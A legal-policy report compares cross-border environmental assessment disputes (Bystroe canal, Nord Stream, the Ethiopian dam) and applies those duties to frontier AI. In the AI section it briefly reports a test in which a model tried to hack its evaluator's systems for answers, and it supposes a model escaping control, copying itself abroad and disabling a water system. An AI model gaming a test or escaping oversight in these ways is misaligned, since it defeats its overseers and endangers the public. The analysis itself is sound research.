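After the Soviet Union broke up, silt blocked the channels that large ships had used to reach the Black Sea through Ukraine's part of the Danube delta. The two remaining routes ran through Romania. Ukraine decided to dredge its own deep-water route along the delta's Bystroe branch. The delta lies mostly in Romania and is a World Heritage site.

Ukraine approved the first phase in April 2004 and started work a month later, according to UNECE's *Report of the Meeting of the Parties to the Convention* (2008). It did not send Romania the EIA until that August. Ukraine said it had not thought it necessary to follow the Espoo Convention in detail because it had not expected significant harm across the border. Romania asked for an inquiry commission, whose three experts reported almost two years later, in July 2006.

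The experts unanimously found that the canal was likely to cause significant harm across the border. The Romanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Proposed navigable waterway in the Bystroe Estuary (Danube delta)* (2014) lists six effects:

- Dredging would change the flow between two branches of the river and the water level, destroying floodplain habitats where fish spawn and birds nest.
- Dumped soil, bank protection and a channel through the offshore sandbar would destroy more habitat.
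- Sediment stirred up by dredging would affect fish downstream.
- Soil dumped at sea would cloud the coastal water.
- Repeated maintenance dredging would prevent fish habitats from recovering.
- Habitat loss and shipping together would affect fish and birds over a large area for a long time.

Ukraine had suspended work in June 2005. In October 2006, it approved the environmental side of the second phase, relying on an EIA that denied any significant harm to Romania. ICPDR's *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006) records that a dredger returned that November, four months after the report, to clear sections that had silted up again. Ukraine did not formally notify Romania until April 2007.

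In June 2007 Ukraine told the Convention's Implementation Committee that it had not yet taken the final decision on the second phase. Relying on that, the Committee completed its findings on 17 January 2008. Three weeks later it learned that Ukraine had approved the work on 28 December 2007. In May 2008 the parties declared Ukraine in breach and issued a caution that would take effect on 31 October unless Ukraine stopped work, repealed the decision and took steps to comply.

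Ukraine withdrew the decision and sent a new notification that August, by its own account to the Council of Europe (2009). *International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms*, a study of two disputes over the Danube, reports that the caution nevertheless took effect and that full-scale work began in 2010. In December 2020 the parties kept the caution in force and described continued dredging as a further breach. The study concludes that Ukraine finished the canal before the international proceedings ended.

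The proceedings had more effect on Ukrainian law. The Committee had found it hard even to tell which of several Ukrainian permits counted as the final decision. Ukraine adopted a new EIA law in 2016, after the EU had paid for a review of its legislation and the parties to the Aarhus Convention had issued three cautions of their own. In November 2022 it signed an agreement with Romania on carrying out cross-border assessments.

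Ukraine also prepared a new version of the canal project. It said in replies published by the Romanian Ministry of Environment that the inquiry commission's conclusions had guided the new EIA. Romania held public consultations on it in 2023. That December, Ukraine declared that it had ended the original project, and Romania accepted that work could continue under environmental conditions, according to Romania Insider's *Ukraine, Romania settle dispute over Bystroye channel in Danube Delta* (2023).

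The first phase therefore went ahead without any change that Romania had negotiated. Romania eventually gained a proper assessment and conditions on future work, but by then ships had been using the canal for years. Public interest in the canal continued after the settlement, and it was in the Romanian news again in August 2026 (Bejan, 2026, *Canalul ucrainean Bâstroe, un vechi subiect tensionat între România și Ucraina*).

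### The Nord Stream pipelines

The first Nord Stream project was a gas pipeline of about 1,200 kilometres from Russia to Germany along the bed of the Baltic Sea. It crossed the waters of Russia, Finland, Sweden, Denmark and Germany, so all five acted as states of origin, even though Russia has never ratified the Espoo Convention. They sent notices in late 2006, more than three years before construction began. Nord Stream, the company behind the project, counted 16 rounds of consultation from April 2006 and published its cross-border report in ten languages.

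The clearest change was to the route around the Danish island of Bornholm. A Danish Energy Agency document describes the route in the original notice as running east and south of the island, outside Denmark's territorial waters. In August 2007 the company decided to move the route north of Bornholm, according to CCB (2009), a network of Baltic environmental groups. It later chose another southern route, through Danish territorial waters.

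The company chose among these routes in close cooperation with Danish authorities, but not only for environmental reasons. Denmark and Poland disputed part of the seabed south of Bornholm, and heavy shipping made the northern route less attractive. The company also dropped a maintenance platform planned near the Swedish island of Gotland. Some Swedes feared Russia could use the platform for spying. The project's location and design did change, but the Espoo consultations were only one of several pressures behind the changes.

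The consultations also gave states a chance to examine construction methods. The Baltic seabed still holds mines and other munitions from the Second World War, and people worried that construction would disturb them. Finland accepted the company's environmental report but left mine clearance to a separate permit, according to The Moscow Times' *Finland Approves Nord Stream Environmental Impact Report*. Finnish authorities could therefore set conditions on how the company cleared the mines, which gave them more power than a right to comment alone would have.

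Estonia, which was not on the pipeline's route, had less influence. It could only try to persuade Finland to use its power to refuse a permit for the Finnish section. According to eesti.ca's *Ministry of the Environment presented Estonia's position to Finland*, Estonia complained that the cross-border report contained only a page and a half on effects in Estonia, and asked Finland to demand a full assessment.

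The consultations did not change the basic plan to carry Russian gas to Germany under the sea. Consultation on Nord Stream 2, a second pair of pipelines, had the same limit. An Estonian environmental group objected that the project conflicted with Europe's climate commitments. The Danish Energy Agency answered that this was not relevant to how the section in Danish waters would affect Estonia. The agency's reading of its task is defensible, but if each state considers only its own section, no state may examine whether the whole pipeline is needed.

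### The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam

In April 2011, Ethiopia began building its largest dam, on the Blue Nile, without first reaching an agreement with Sudan or Egypt downstream. The reservoir can hold 74 billion cubic metres, more than the river carries past the dam in an average year. Egypt gets nearly all its fresh water from the Nile and feared shortages while Ethiopia filled the reservoir and during any long drought afterwards.

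In 2012 the three countries set up a panel of ten experts, two from each country and four from elsewhere. The panel reported in May 2013, when construction was well under way. It recommended further engineering work to make the dam safer and found that Ethiopia's studies of downstream effects were inadequate. It called for two more studies, one modelling the river's flow and the other assessing environmental and social effects in all three countries.

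In March 2015 the three leaders signed a Declaration of Principles. They promised to use the studies to agree on rules for the first filling and for operating the dam, within 15 months of the studies' start. They were to agree on the filling rules "in parallel with" construction. Egypt argued that Ethiopia therefore had to wait for an agreement before filling the reservoir, while Ethiopia regarded filling as part of construction. The declaration gave no court the power to decide disputes, and all three countries had to agree before they could ask for mediation.

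The countries could not agree on the baseline for the studies, so the consultants never completed them. Talks sponsored by the United States and the World Bank failed in early 2020, and Ethiopia started filling the reservoir that July. It inaugurated the dam in September 2025. The three countries still had no agreement on its operation in January 2026, when President Trump offered to resume American mediation. By then the negotiators could influence how Ethiopia releases water in dry years and what data it shares, but not the dam's size or the first filling.

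The panel had some influence on the dam's engineering. In the 2015 declaration, Egypt and Sudan acknowledged Ethiopia's work on the panel's safety recommendations, and Ethiopia promised to complete it. Ethiopia had its own reasons to want a stable dam, so this was the easiest advice to accept. Ethiopia did not accept outside control over how fast it filled the reservoir, an issue on which its interests conflicted with Egypt's.

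### What wider research has found

Three prominent disputes cannot show what usually happens. The Espoo Convention's periodic reviews cover many more cases, but they rely on governments' own answers to a questionnaire and mostly cover whether governments followed the procedure. In the review the parties adopted in 2008, eight governments said they did not need to improve how they applied the Convention. One was the United Kingdom, which the Implementation Committee later found in breach over Hinkley Point C. Switzerland said it was working on recording its cross-border cases systematically, so it could not yet easily count them.

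The same review shows why better data may be hard to get. Six governments wanted a shorter questionnaire, and Hungary wanted more time between reports because cross-border assessments take so long. A useful study would have to compare each project's first design with what the company built. That would take more information than most governments were willing to report.

Research on domestic EIAs gives modest grounds for optimism. *The Effect of Environmental Assessment on UK Local Planning Authority Decisions* (Wood and Jones, 1997) examined 40 British cases and found that EIAs were changing planning decisions only gradually. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore and colleagues, 2004) reviewed earlier research and concluded that EIAs played a limited role in design and approval decisions. It suggested that slower effects, such as changes in how officials and companies think,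 might matter more than researchers usually assumed.

An assessment is unlikely to do more for people in a neighbouring state than for the citizens of the state that carries it out. John Knox makes a related argument in *The Myth and Reality of Transboundary Environmental Impact Assessment* (2002). In his view, the treaties on cross-border EIAs mainly extend domestic EIA laws to effects abroad, so that a state gives foreigners the same procedural protection as its own public. Lawyers often explain these EIAs as a way to enforce the ban on transboundary harm, but Knox considers this a myth because the treaties let a state approve a harmful project once it has followed the procedure.

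Knox's account explains why results differ so much between countries. A country with a strong EIA law can include its neighbours in a procedure that companies already take seriously. Ukraine's law in 2004 did not clearly provide for cross-border assessment, so Romania had little to take part in. But Knox's account fits the Espoo Convention less well on some points, because the Convention also creates duties between governments, whatever their domestic law provides.

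Neil Craik (2008) is more hopeful in *The International Law of Environmental Impact Assessment*. He argues that a procedure can shape decisions without dictating them. A government that has to publish its reasons and answer its neighbours finds it harder to defend a careless choice. Officials who repeatedly consider effects abroad may come to see avoiding them as part of their job. Ukraine's change of approach between 2004 and 2023 is consistent with this, but years of criticism from the Convention's parties and Ukraine's wish for closer ties with the EU, which Romania had joined, may also explain the change.

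### Why the effect is hard to measure

The most successful consultations may leave no record of their effect. A company that expects a neighbouring state to object may choose a site farther from the border before it sends anyone a plan. The official file then shows no objections and no changes to the project.

Suppose companies in Northland plan 100 projects near the border. They alter 30 before notifying Southland because they expect objections. They alter another 20 after consultation, but would have made half of those changes anyway to save money. Five other projects lead to court cases, and Northland builds all five as planned.

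| What a researcher studies | Share of projects that appear to have changed |
|---|---|
| The five court cases | 0% |
| All 100 official files | 20% |
| The true effect of the procedure | 40% |

The example shows why disputed cases are a poor sample, since States go to court when consultation has failed and rarely publicize the talks that worked. Nobody knows the real proportions, and the procedure's effect could also be smaller than the files suggest.

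Environmental results are just as hard to trace. Romania reported in 2014 that avocets, a wading bird, no longer nested on an islet near the Bystroe canal. By Romania's own figures, the colony had grown from 5 pairs in 2001 to 80 in 2011, after years of dredging, then disappeared in 2012, when several other species also vanished from the islet. This looks more like a sudden event than a gradual effect of the canal, though dredging may have made the colonies more vulnerable. Ukraine rejected the Romanian experts' findings.

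The evidence on sturgeon is even weaker. Romania began tagging adult fish across the delta only in 2009, five years after the first dredging, and overfishing had already reduced their numbers. Bejan reports that Romanian works since the nineteenth century had also cut the share of the Danube's water in the Chilia branch, which leads to the canal, from 60 to 40 per cent. Without measurements from before construction, neither country can convincingly separate the canal's effects from those of other causes.

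### When consultation makes a difference

Five of the best-documented disputes suggest some conditions that help.

| Project | Notice before work began? | Whose approval or money did the builder need? | Who could rule on the dispute? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Lanoux | Yes | No other state's | Arbitrators | Redesign to return all the water |
| Nord Stream | Yes | Five states and outside lenders | National courts, on permits | New route, no platform near Gotland |
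| Botnia pulp mill | Not as the treaty required | An international lender | International Court of Justice | Same site, joint monitoring after opening |
| Bystroe canal | Not as the Convention required | No other state's | Inquiry commission, on facts only | Little change at first, new assessment in 2023 |
| Ethiopian dam | No | No other state's | Nobody | Safety work, no agreement on filling |

Early notice appears to matter most, because plans are easier to change before construction starts. Lake Lanoux and Nord Stream changed most, and in both cases the other states saw the plans before the main work began. Nord Stream's builders could choose between routes around Bornholm, but a different site for Ethiopia's dam was no longer realistic once construction had started. Early notice is not enough if the government planning the project has already ruled out the alternatives, as Lithuania suspected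 with the site at Ostrovets.

When a project depends on outside financing, an affected state can also apply pressure through the lender. The World Bank, for example, normally requires notice to other states on a river before it finances a project there. Ethiopia paid for its dam largely with domestic funds, including bonds sold to its citizens, so no lender could require it to notify Egypt or reach an agreement with Egypt. But lenders act to protect their own reputation and investment, and this may not meet the affected state's needs.

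A third party able to rule on the dispute can also encourage concessions, as it probably did at Lake Lanoux, but it has to act in time. The International Court of Justice ruled on the Botnia mill more than two years after the mill opened, and the Bystroe inquiry reported after Ukraine had carried out most of the first phase. An affected state therefore gains more from a quick decision on a single question, such as whether work must pause for an assessment, than from a full judgment after construction is finished.

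## Which states are responsible for frontier AI, and which are exposed to it

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is harder to fit into the law on transboundary hazards than canals, dams and reactors, which stand in a known place and have familiar physical dangers. A developer *trains* a model by running enormous computations in data centres. This produces a file of numbers called *weights*, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

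The Council of Europe's 2024 convention was the first binding treaty on AI, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) points out that it does not specifically address threats to human survival. Much therefore depends on whether older, general duties apply. Customary duties would bind even a state that refused to join an AI treaty. Similarly, the United States remains bound by customary climate law after leaving the Paris Agreement, as Foster notes in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*.

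### Is the harm physical?

The 2001 articles on prevention cover only harm that results from an activity's physical consequences. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) describes loss of control over frontier systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm as inherently transboundary risks. Some of these risks meet the requirement of physical consequences better than others.

If a group uses a model's advice to make a pathogen and the disease spreads to other countries, the deaths are plainly physical harm. But the International Law Commission requires the consequences to arise "out of the very nature of the activity", and the model supplied only instructions, which, unlike a virus that spreads by itself, harm nobody until someone follows them.

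In a second scenario, hackers use a model to find a flaw in the software that runs another country's power grid, and they cut the supply in midwinter. The attack travels as data, but it opens switches and leaves hospitals without power. The articles should cover it, because they require physical consequences but do not say that the harm must cross the border in a physical form such as smoke or water. The theft of bank records would be much harder to include.

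Suppose a developer loses control of a model during testing, and the model copies itself to servers abroad and disables a water system while trying to obtain more computing power. Nobody chose to attack anyone, so this resembles the Commission's example of weapons exploding in storage, which the articles cover. A government could object that software is not explosive and that the danger depends on which machines are connected to it, although the danger from a dam also depends on who lives below it.

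Some lawyers think customary law reaches beyond physical harm. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) traces the duty to prevent harm to disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, long before governments worried about the environment. It also cites state practice on lost revenue, anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. Costa Rica's official position is that the duty covers non-physical harm, including harm from online incitement and disinformation.

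However, one state's position does not create customary international law, and governments have agreed in United Nations talks only to a voluntary norm of due diligence in cyberspace. A complaint about AI-generated disinformation would therefore have a much weaker legal basis than one about a blackout.

### Does a user's choice break the link?

In the pathogen and power grid scenarios, a person decides to do harm. The articles do not cover a weapons stockpile merely because someone might use the weapons in a war, and a government could argue that a model is just as harmless until someone misuses it. The comparison is imperfect because going to war is a government's decision, subject to separate rules on the use of force, whereas the person misusing a model may be a criminal whom no government directs.

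Whether the misuse was foreseeable is a better test. Marques (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace*, applies it to states' own cyber operations, arguing that a state remains responsible when an adversary exploits well-documented weaknesses in its AI system, and that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain of causation. By the same reasoning, a developer's home state could not call misuse unforeseeable if the misuse relied on a published method of bypassing the model's safeguards.

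English lawyers use a similar test but reach a more cautious result. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe victims a duty of care for unforeseeable uses, and that foreseeability may be hard to show for any particular use.

Causation matters mainly when a victim claims compensation. The duty to assess depends on risk, and Costa Rica breached it when it built a road along the San Juan River, although Nicaragua never proved that the road caused significant harm. For a frontier model, an assessment could estimate how much the model adds to what an attacker can already do with a textbook and a search engine. If it adds very little, there is little reason to notify other states.

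An affected state could also invoke the *Corfu Channel* rule against knowingly allowing acts contrary to other states' rights, because the rule does not require physical harm. Coco and Dias read "knowingly" to include what the state should have known. In their view, a state should expect failures when people use an AI system in situations it was not trained for. But they accept that a state breaches the rule only once an act contrary to another state's rights takes place, so the rule is more useful to a victim than to a government demanding an assessment in advance.

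### The duty to protect life

Druzin and colleagues start from human rights instead. States must protect life even against threats no human directs, such as natural disasters. The UN Human Rights Committee requires them to act on reasonably foreseeable threats, even if no one dies. In a case against Australia, it considered dangers that rising seas would pose in 10 to 15 years. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that a state can be responsible for harm to people abroad from activities on its territory. Druzin and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. They conclude that states are already obliged to regulate AI, with rules on matters such as licensing, security and supervision.

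*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a state may sometimes be responsible for failing to protect civilians from being killed by non-state actors, which might include AI.

The argument is weakest where it extends precaution to AI. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution when discussing environmental threats, and the European Court of Human Rights has in some cases required a "real and immediate" risk to life. In 2024 the European court refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other states over their greenhouse gas emissions, so it protects people abroad less broadly than the Inter-American Court does.

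There is also a policy objection from the legal scholar McGinnis, quoted by Druzin and colleagues, that governments should wait until they know more because AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about existential risk. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate.

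The human rights argument for some duty to regulate is reasonable, since a government that must protect people from a badly run reservoir can hardly ignore a technology that might kill far more of them. But a state could regulate its developers strictly without telling any other government what it had found. The argument therefore supports a duty to assess risks better than it supports a duty to notify other states.

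### What a government should foresee

The Commission's test is what a "properly informed observer" knew or ought to have known. In 2026, such an observer would have many sources to draw on, including the latest International AI Safety Report. The report, published by Britain's technology department (DSIT, 2026), reviews what researchers know about the abilities and dangers of advanced AI. Governments that supported the report do not necessarily share its views, so it is not an admission by any of them, but they would find it hard to claim that they were unaware of the dangers it describes.

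Officials and developers have also acknowledged severe risks from AI. Druzin and colleagues quote Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, telling the UN General Assembly in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They list Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those worried about existential risk. The United States and China both recognize AI's gravest dangers, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*.

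Incidents are stronger evidence than warnings. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* describes a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model tried to break into the institute's systems to find answers to an impossible task. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude to try to compromise American government systems.

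The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, would class frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity. The bill concerns who pays for damage, but if the same label applied under the 2001 articles, governments would owe a much higher standard of care.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that some harms emerge only when people use a system in the real world, and that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst ones. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that states "arguably" have a duty of care over AI agents developed on their territory. But it adds that responsibility usually covers foreseeable harm, and that agents, which act without constant human supervision, may behave unpredictably.

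This uncertainty would excuse a government for failing to anticipate a wholly new kind of accident, but not for ignoring misuse for hacking, which has already happened. The best evidence will often be a developer's own tests of a particular model. A government cannot escape the duty by declining to ask for the results, because the legal standard covers what it ought to have known as well as what it knew.

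### One developer, several states of origin

Suppose a company incorporated in Northland trains a model in rented data centres in Eastland and Westland. The company serves users everywhere from those data centres and publishes the weights a year later. A company in Southland adapts the model for its own customers. The Commission's rules suggest the following states of origin.

| Activity | Where it takes place | State of origin |
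|---|---|---|
| Training | Eastland and Westland, with staff in Northland directing the work | All three |
| Serving users | Eastland and Westland, under Northland's company | All three, though Northland's link is weaker if staff there do little |
| Publishing the weights | Northland, where staff take the decision and upload the file | Northland |
| Adapting the published model | Southland | Southland |

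The Commission treats territory as the dominant test, which prevails when jurisdictions compete. Northland has a territorial link as well as incorporation, because staff there choose the training data, write the code and decide when to stop. With incorporation alone, its claim would be weaker than Eastland's and Westland's. Where several states have jurisdiction, each must comply individually and, when appropriate, jointly, as five states did for the Nord Stream pipeline.

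Applied strictly, the preference for territory would put much of the burden on the wrong government. Eastland can inspect the building and measure its electricity use, but it may not know what its tenant is training. Northland can demand the company's test results. The law sometimes places the duties on a state other than the territorial one, such as the flag state when a foreign ship passes through another country's waters, but no similar rule exists for data centres. The practical answer is a joint procedure in which Northland leads the assessment and the other two states supply what they know.

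*Control* has a narrower meaning here than in company law. It covers unlawful occupation and cases where a state briefly takes over events in another state's jurisdiction. If Westland's intelligence service seized control of the model running in Eastland, Westland would have the duties of prevention, provided Eastland could show that it had lost the ability to act.

Chesterman (2021) warns in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that it may be impossible to link some harmful AI systems to any jurisdiction. This problem is serious once copies of a model are running on servers around the world, but less so during frontier training, which needs large data centres that can be traced through their addresses and electricity bills.

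### What changes when the weights are public

While the company runs the model itself, it can watch for misuse, repair a safeguard or shut the service down. It can't do any of this with copies others have downloaded. Publishing the model therefore deserves its own assessment, even if Northland has already approved the training. The 2001 articles support this by requiring new authorization for a major change that increases the risk or alters its nature.

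Once the model is published, Southland becomes the state of origin for what companies on its territory do with it, although it had no say in the release. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model, such as Meta's Llama. If the chatbot gives false health advice, the local firm's liability is relatively clear, but the foreign developer's responsibility is legally unsettled. American companies such as Airbnb also use Chinese open models. A country can therefore be the state of origin for one model and depend on another government's assessment of a different one.

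Southland cannot rely on the treaties that let a state refuse hazardous cargo, because a public download has no particular destination. Openness does let Southland's own experts test the model without trusting Northland's account, but only once it is too late to prevent the release.

Northland's duties may also outlast the activity itself, because the Article 12 duty to exchange information can continue when an activity leaves behind nuclear waste or other materials that need monitoring. Published weights fit this description quite well, although, unlike stored waste, they can be copied without limit. If the company later learned that a cheap modification removes the model's safeguards, Northland would have a strong reason to tell other governments.

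### If every state is exposed

A model that can help attack any power grid endangers almost every country. The 2001 articles allow for more than one affected state, and they do not require the risk to be unique to any of them. Such a requirement would make little sense, because a state of origin would owe less as it endangered more countries. The climate opinions support this reading, and AI is a simpler case in one respect, because a single model might cause significant harm by itself, whereas a single oil field adds only a tiny amount to climate change.

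A state that has received no notice must still document its grounds for concern. Southland could do this if published tests showed that the model could exploit the type of controller used in its grid. The Commission recognizes that an affected state may know better than anyone which features of an activity could harm it. But if the tests are secret, Southland knows its own weaknesses and lacks the evidence of the model's abilities that it needs to make its case.

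Sending a separate diplomatic note to each of almost 200 governments would be slow but possible. When information might affect many states, the Commission accepts that it can be sent through a competent international organization. The Commission was discussing activities already under way, but the same method would suit a first notice. CFR's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global* describes the United Nations as a possible coordinating body for cross-border AI agreements, but the 2001 articles cannot oblige any organization to take on the work.

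Governments lack such a channel. When the chatbot Grok generated sexualized deepfakes, Indonesia banned it and Britain's regulator demanded answers, but neither could act beyond its own borders, Just Security reports. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has a 24-hour contact network, but only for its parties and for law enforcement.

Northland may also learn only after the release that another state is affected. Suppose researchers find, months later, that the model is unusually good at attacking an old type of water-treatment system common in Southland. Northland would then have to notify Southland within a reasonable time. If the company still controlled the model, Northland could also order the company to block such attacks. With the weights public, Southland would have to replace or disconnect the vulnerable equipment itself, and an early warning would be the most useful help Northland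 could give.

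## Proposals to assess and notify frontier AI across borders

Most notification rules for frontier AI require a developer to tell its own regulator about a powerful model or an accident. Very few require anyone to tell another government, and no international body is responsible for receiving such notices. Proposed remedies range from a hotline between two governments to a treaty that would cap the size of training runs.

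### Telling a developer's own regulator

The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act both identify frontier models by *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, while California's threshold is 10²⁶.

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power long before a large training run, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The Act also requires the company to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

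These duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so European officials can learn about a foreign model directly from its developer, without the involvement of the developer's home government. In the River Uruguay case, information from companies could not replace notice from the state, but here it may be the only information a foreign government gets. The arrangement also depends on the size of the European market, since a small country that made the same demand might lose access to the model.

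In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. The Office may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

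A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would override these state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

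### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In September 2026, he called for slower gains in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the general pace of development.

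The "speed limit" on AI proposed by Anthropic CEO Amodei is a domestic standstill. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The wait could grow over time (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)).

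Under the Espoo Convention or the River Uruguay treaty, a state planning a project waits so that its neighbour can study the project and reply. Amodei's plan gives other states no such role. It mentions them mainly in a separate call for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Other countries would benefit indirectly from better-tested models and from anything the evaluators published.

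Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, makes an objection that matters more to other states. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States probably cannot do it alone. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The disagreement between Lifland and Amodei depends largely on how long the safety work will take, since a few months of extra care might fit within the American lead but several years would not.

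### A channel between the United States and China

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". They also agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)), and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

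The channel is the clearest step so far towards notice between governments, but an incident channel resembles the emergency warnings in the 1986 nuclear accident convention more than prior notice of a planned activity. Its value will depend on what counts as an incident and how soon each side must report one, and the White House summary that The Korea Times quotes does not specify either. The channel also covers only two countries, although an accident with an American or Chinese model could harm many others.

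When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that both leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would limit how each state uses AI but would not require it to tell the other what it is building. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two sides still disagreed about AI chips and export controls.

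### Treaties and international bodies

Trump also told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A general notification treaty therefore looks unlikely for now, at least with the United States as a party.

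Under existing arrangements, governments and companies mostly share general information. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI requires parties to manage risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to exchange relevant information as appropriate. It sets no compute threshold or reply period. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to summarize research on AI and an annual dialogue for governments, but assigned neither to handle notices about particular models. The OECD publishes reports in which companies voluntarily describe how they manage AI risks.

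A framework convention could start with a general duty to notify and leave thresholds to later protocols, which the parties could update more easily. This would address the International Law Commission's worry that a fixed list of dangerous activities soon goes out of date.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a much stricter treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a tenth of the EU's threshold) and require monitoring of smaller runs and tracking of AI chips. Lifland cites it as one possible model for an international slowdown.

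Critics usually object that nobody could verify such treaties. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use, but these figures alone do not show whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers. The objection is strong against a ban, because a single hidden training run could defeat its purpose. A duty to notify is easier to police in one respect, since releasing a powerful model proves that somebody trained it, and other governments can then check whether they received notice. This check does not work for models that a company or an army keeps for itself.

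### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Events in the first week of December 2026 showed how governments share a dangerous AI discovery when no procedure exists. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement, the companies said they had promptly told the United States government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026).

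| Date | Who learned of it | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| "In recent months" | United States government | The weaknesses, from the companies |
| 2 December | The public | AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use |
| By 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | The discovery, from its American partner through classified channels |
| 5 December | The public | Anthropic and OpenAI had made the discoveries, and the flaws were in the underlying mathematics |

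On 2 December three American agencies said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to *post-quantum* cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). Eight large technology companies supported the advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The next day the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. When asked who had made the discovery, he referred questions to the Americans (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

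The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and did not name the algorithms. Without the dates, other states cannot tell how long the United States knew before they did. Britain heard through an intelligence partnership. A country without such a partnership may have learned of the problem from the press, even if its banks and ministries relied on the same algorithms.

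The customary duty to notify does not fit the case neatly. Neither company created the flaws, which already existed, and stolen data are hard to treat as physical harm. The *Corfu Channel* rule is not a close match either, since Albania's mines lay in its own waters. Under an untested argument, the United States might have owed notice of a related activity, the testing of models able to find such flaws, because anyone who stole the models or the results could attack systems abroad.

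The need for secrecy is a serious objection to any wider duty, because telling almost 200 governments how to break an encryption method would be close to publishing the attack. The December disclosures are a good reply to this objection, because other countries learned that they should adopt the newer standards without learning how the attack worked. Several of the companies supporting the change also run services around the world, so they can protect many foreign users directly.

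However, the limited information caused confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had published separate research on a theoretical attack against the newer standards, and outsiders could not at first tell whether the official warnings concerned the same problem. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. A joint notice to all governments on the first day, listing the unaffected standards, might have avoided some of the confusion without helping attackers.

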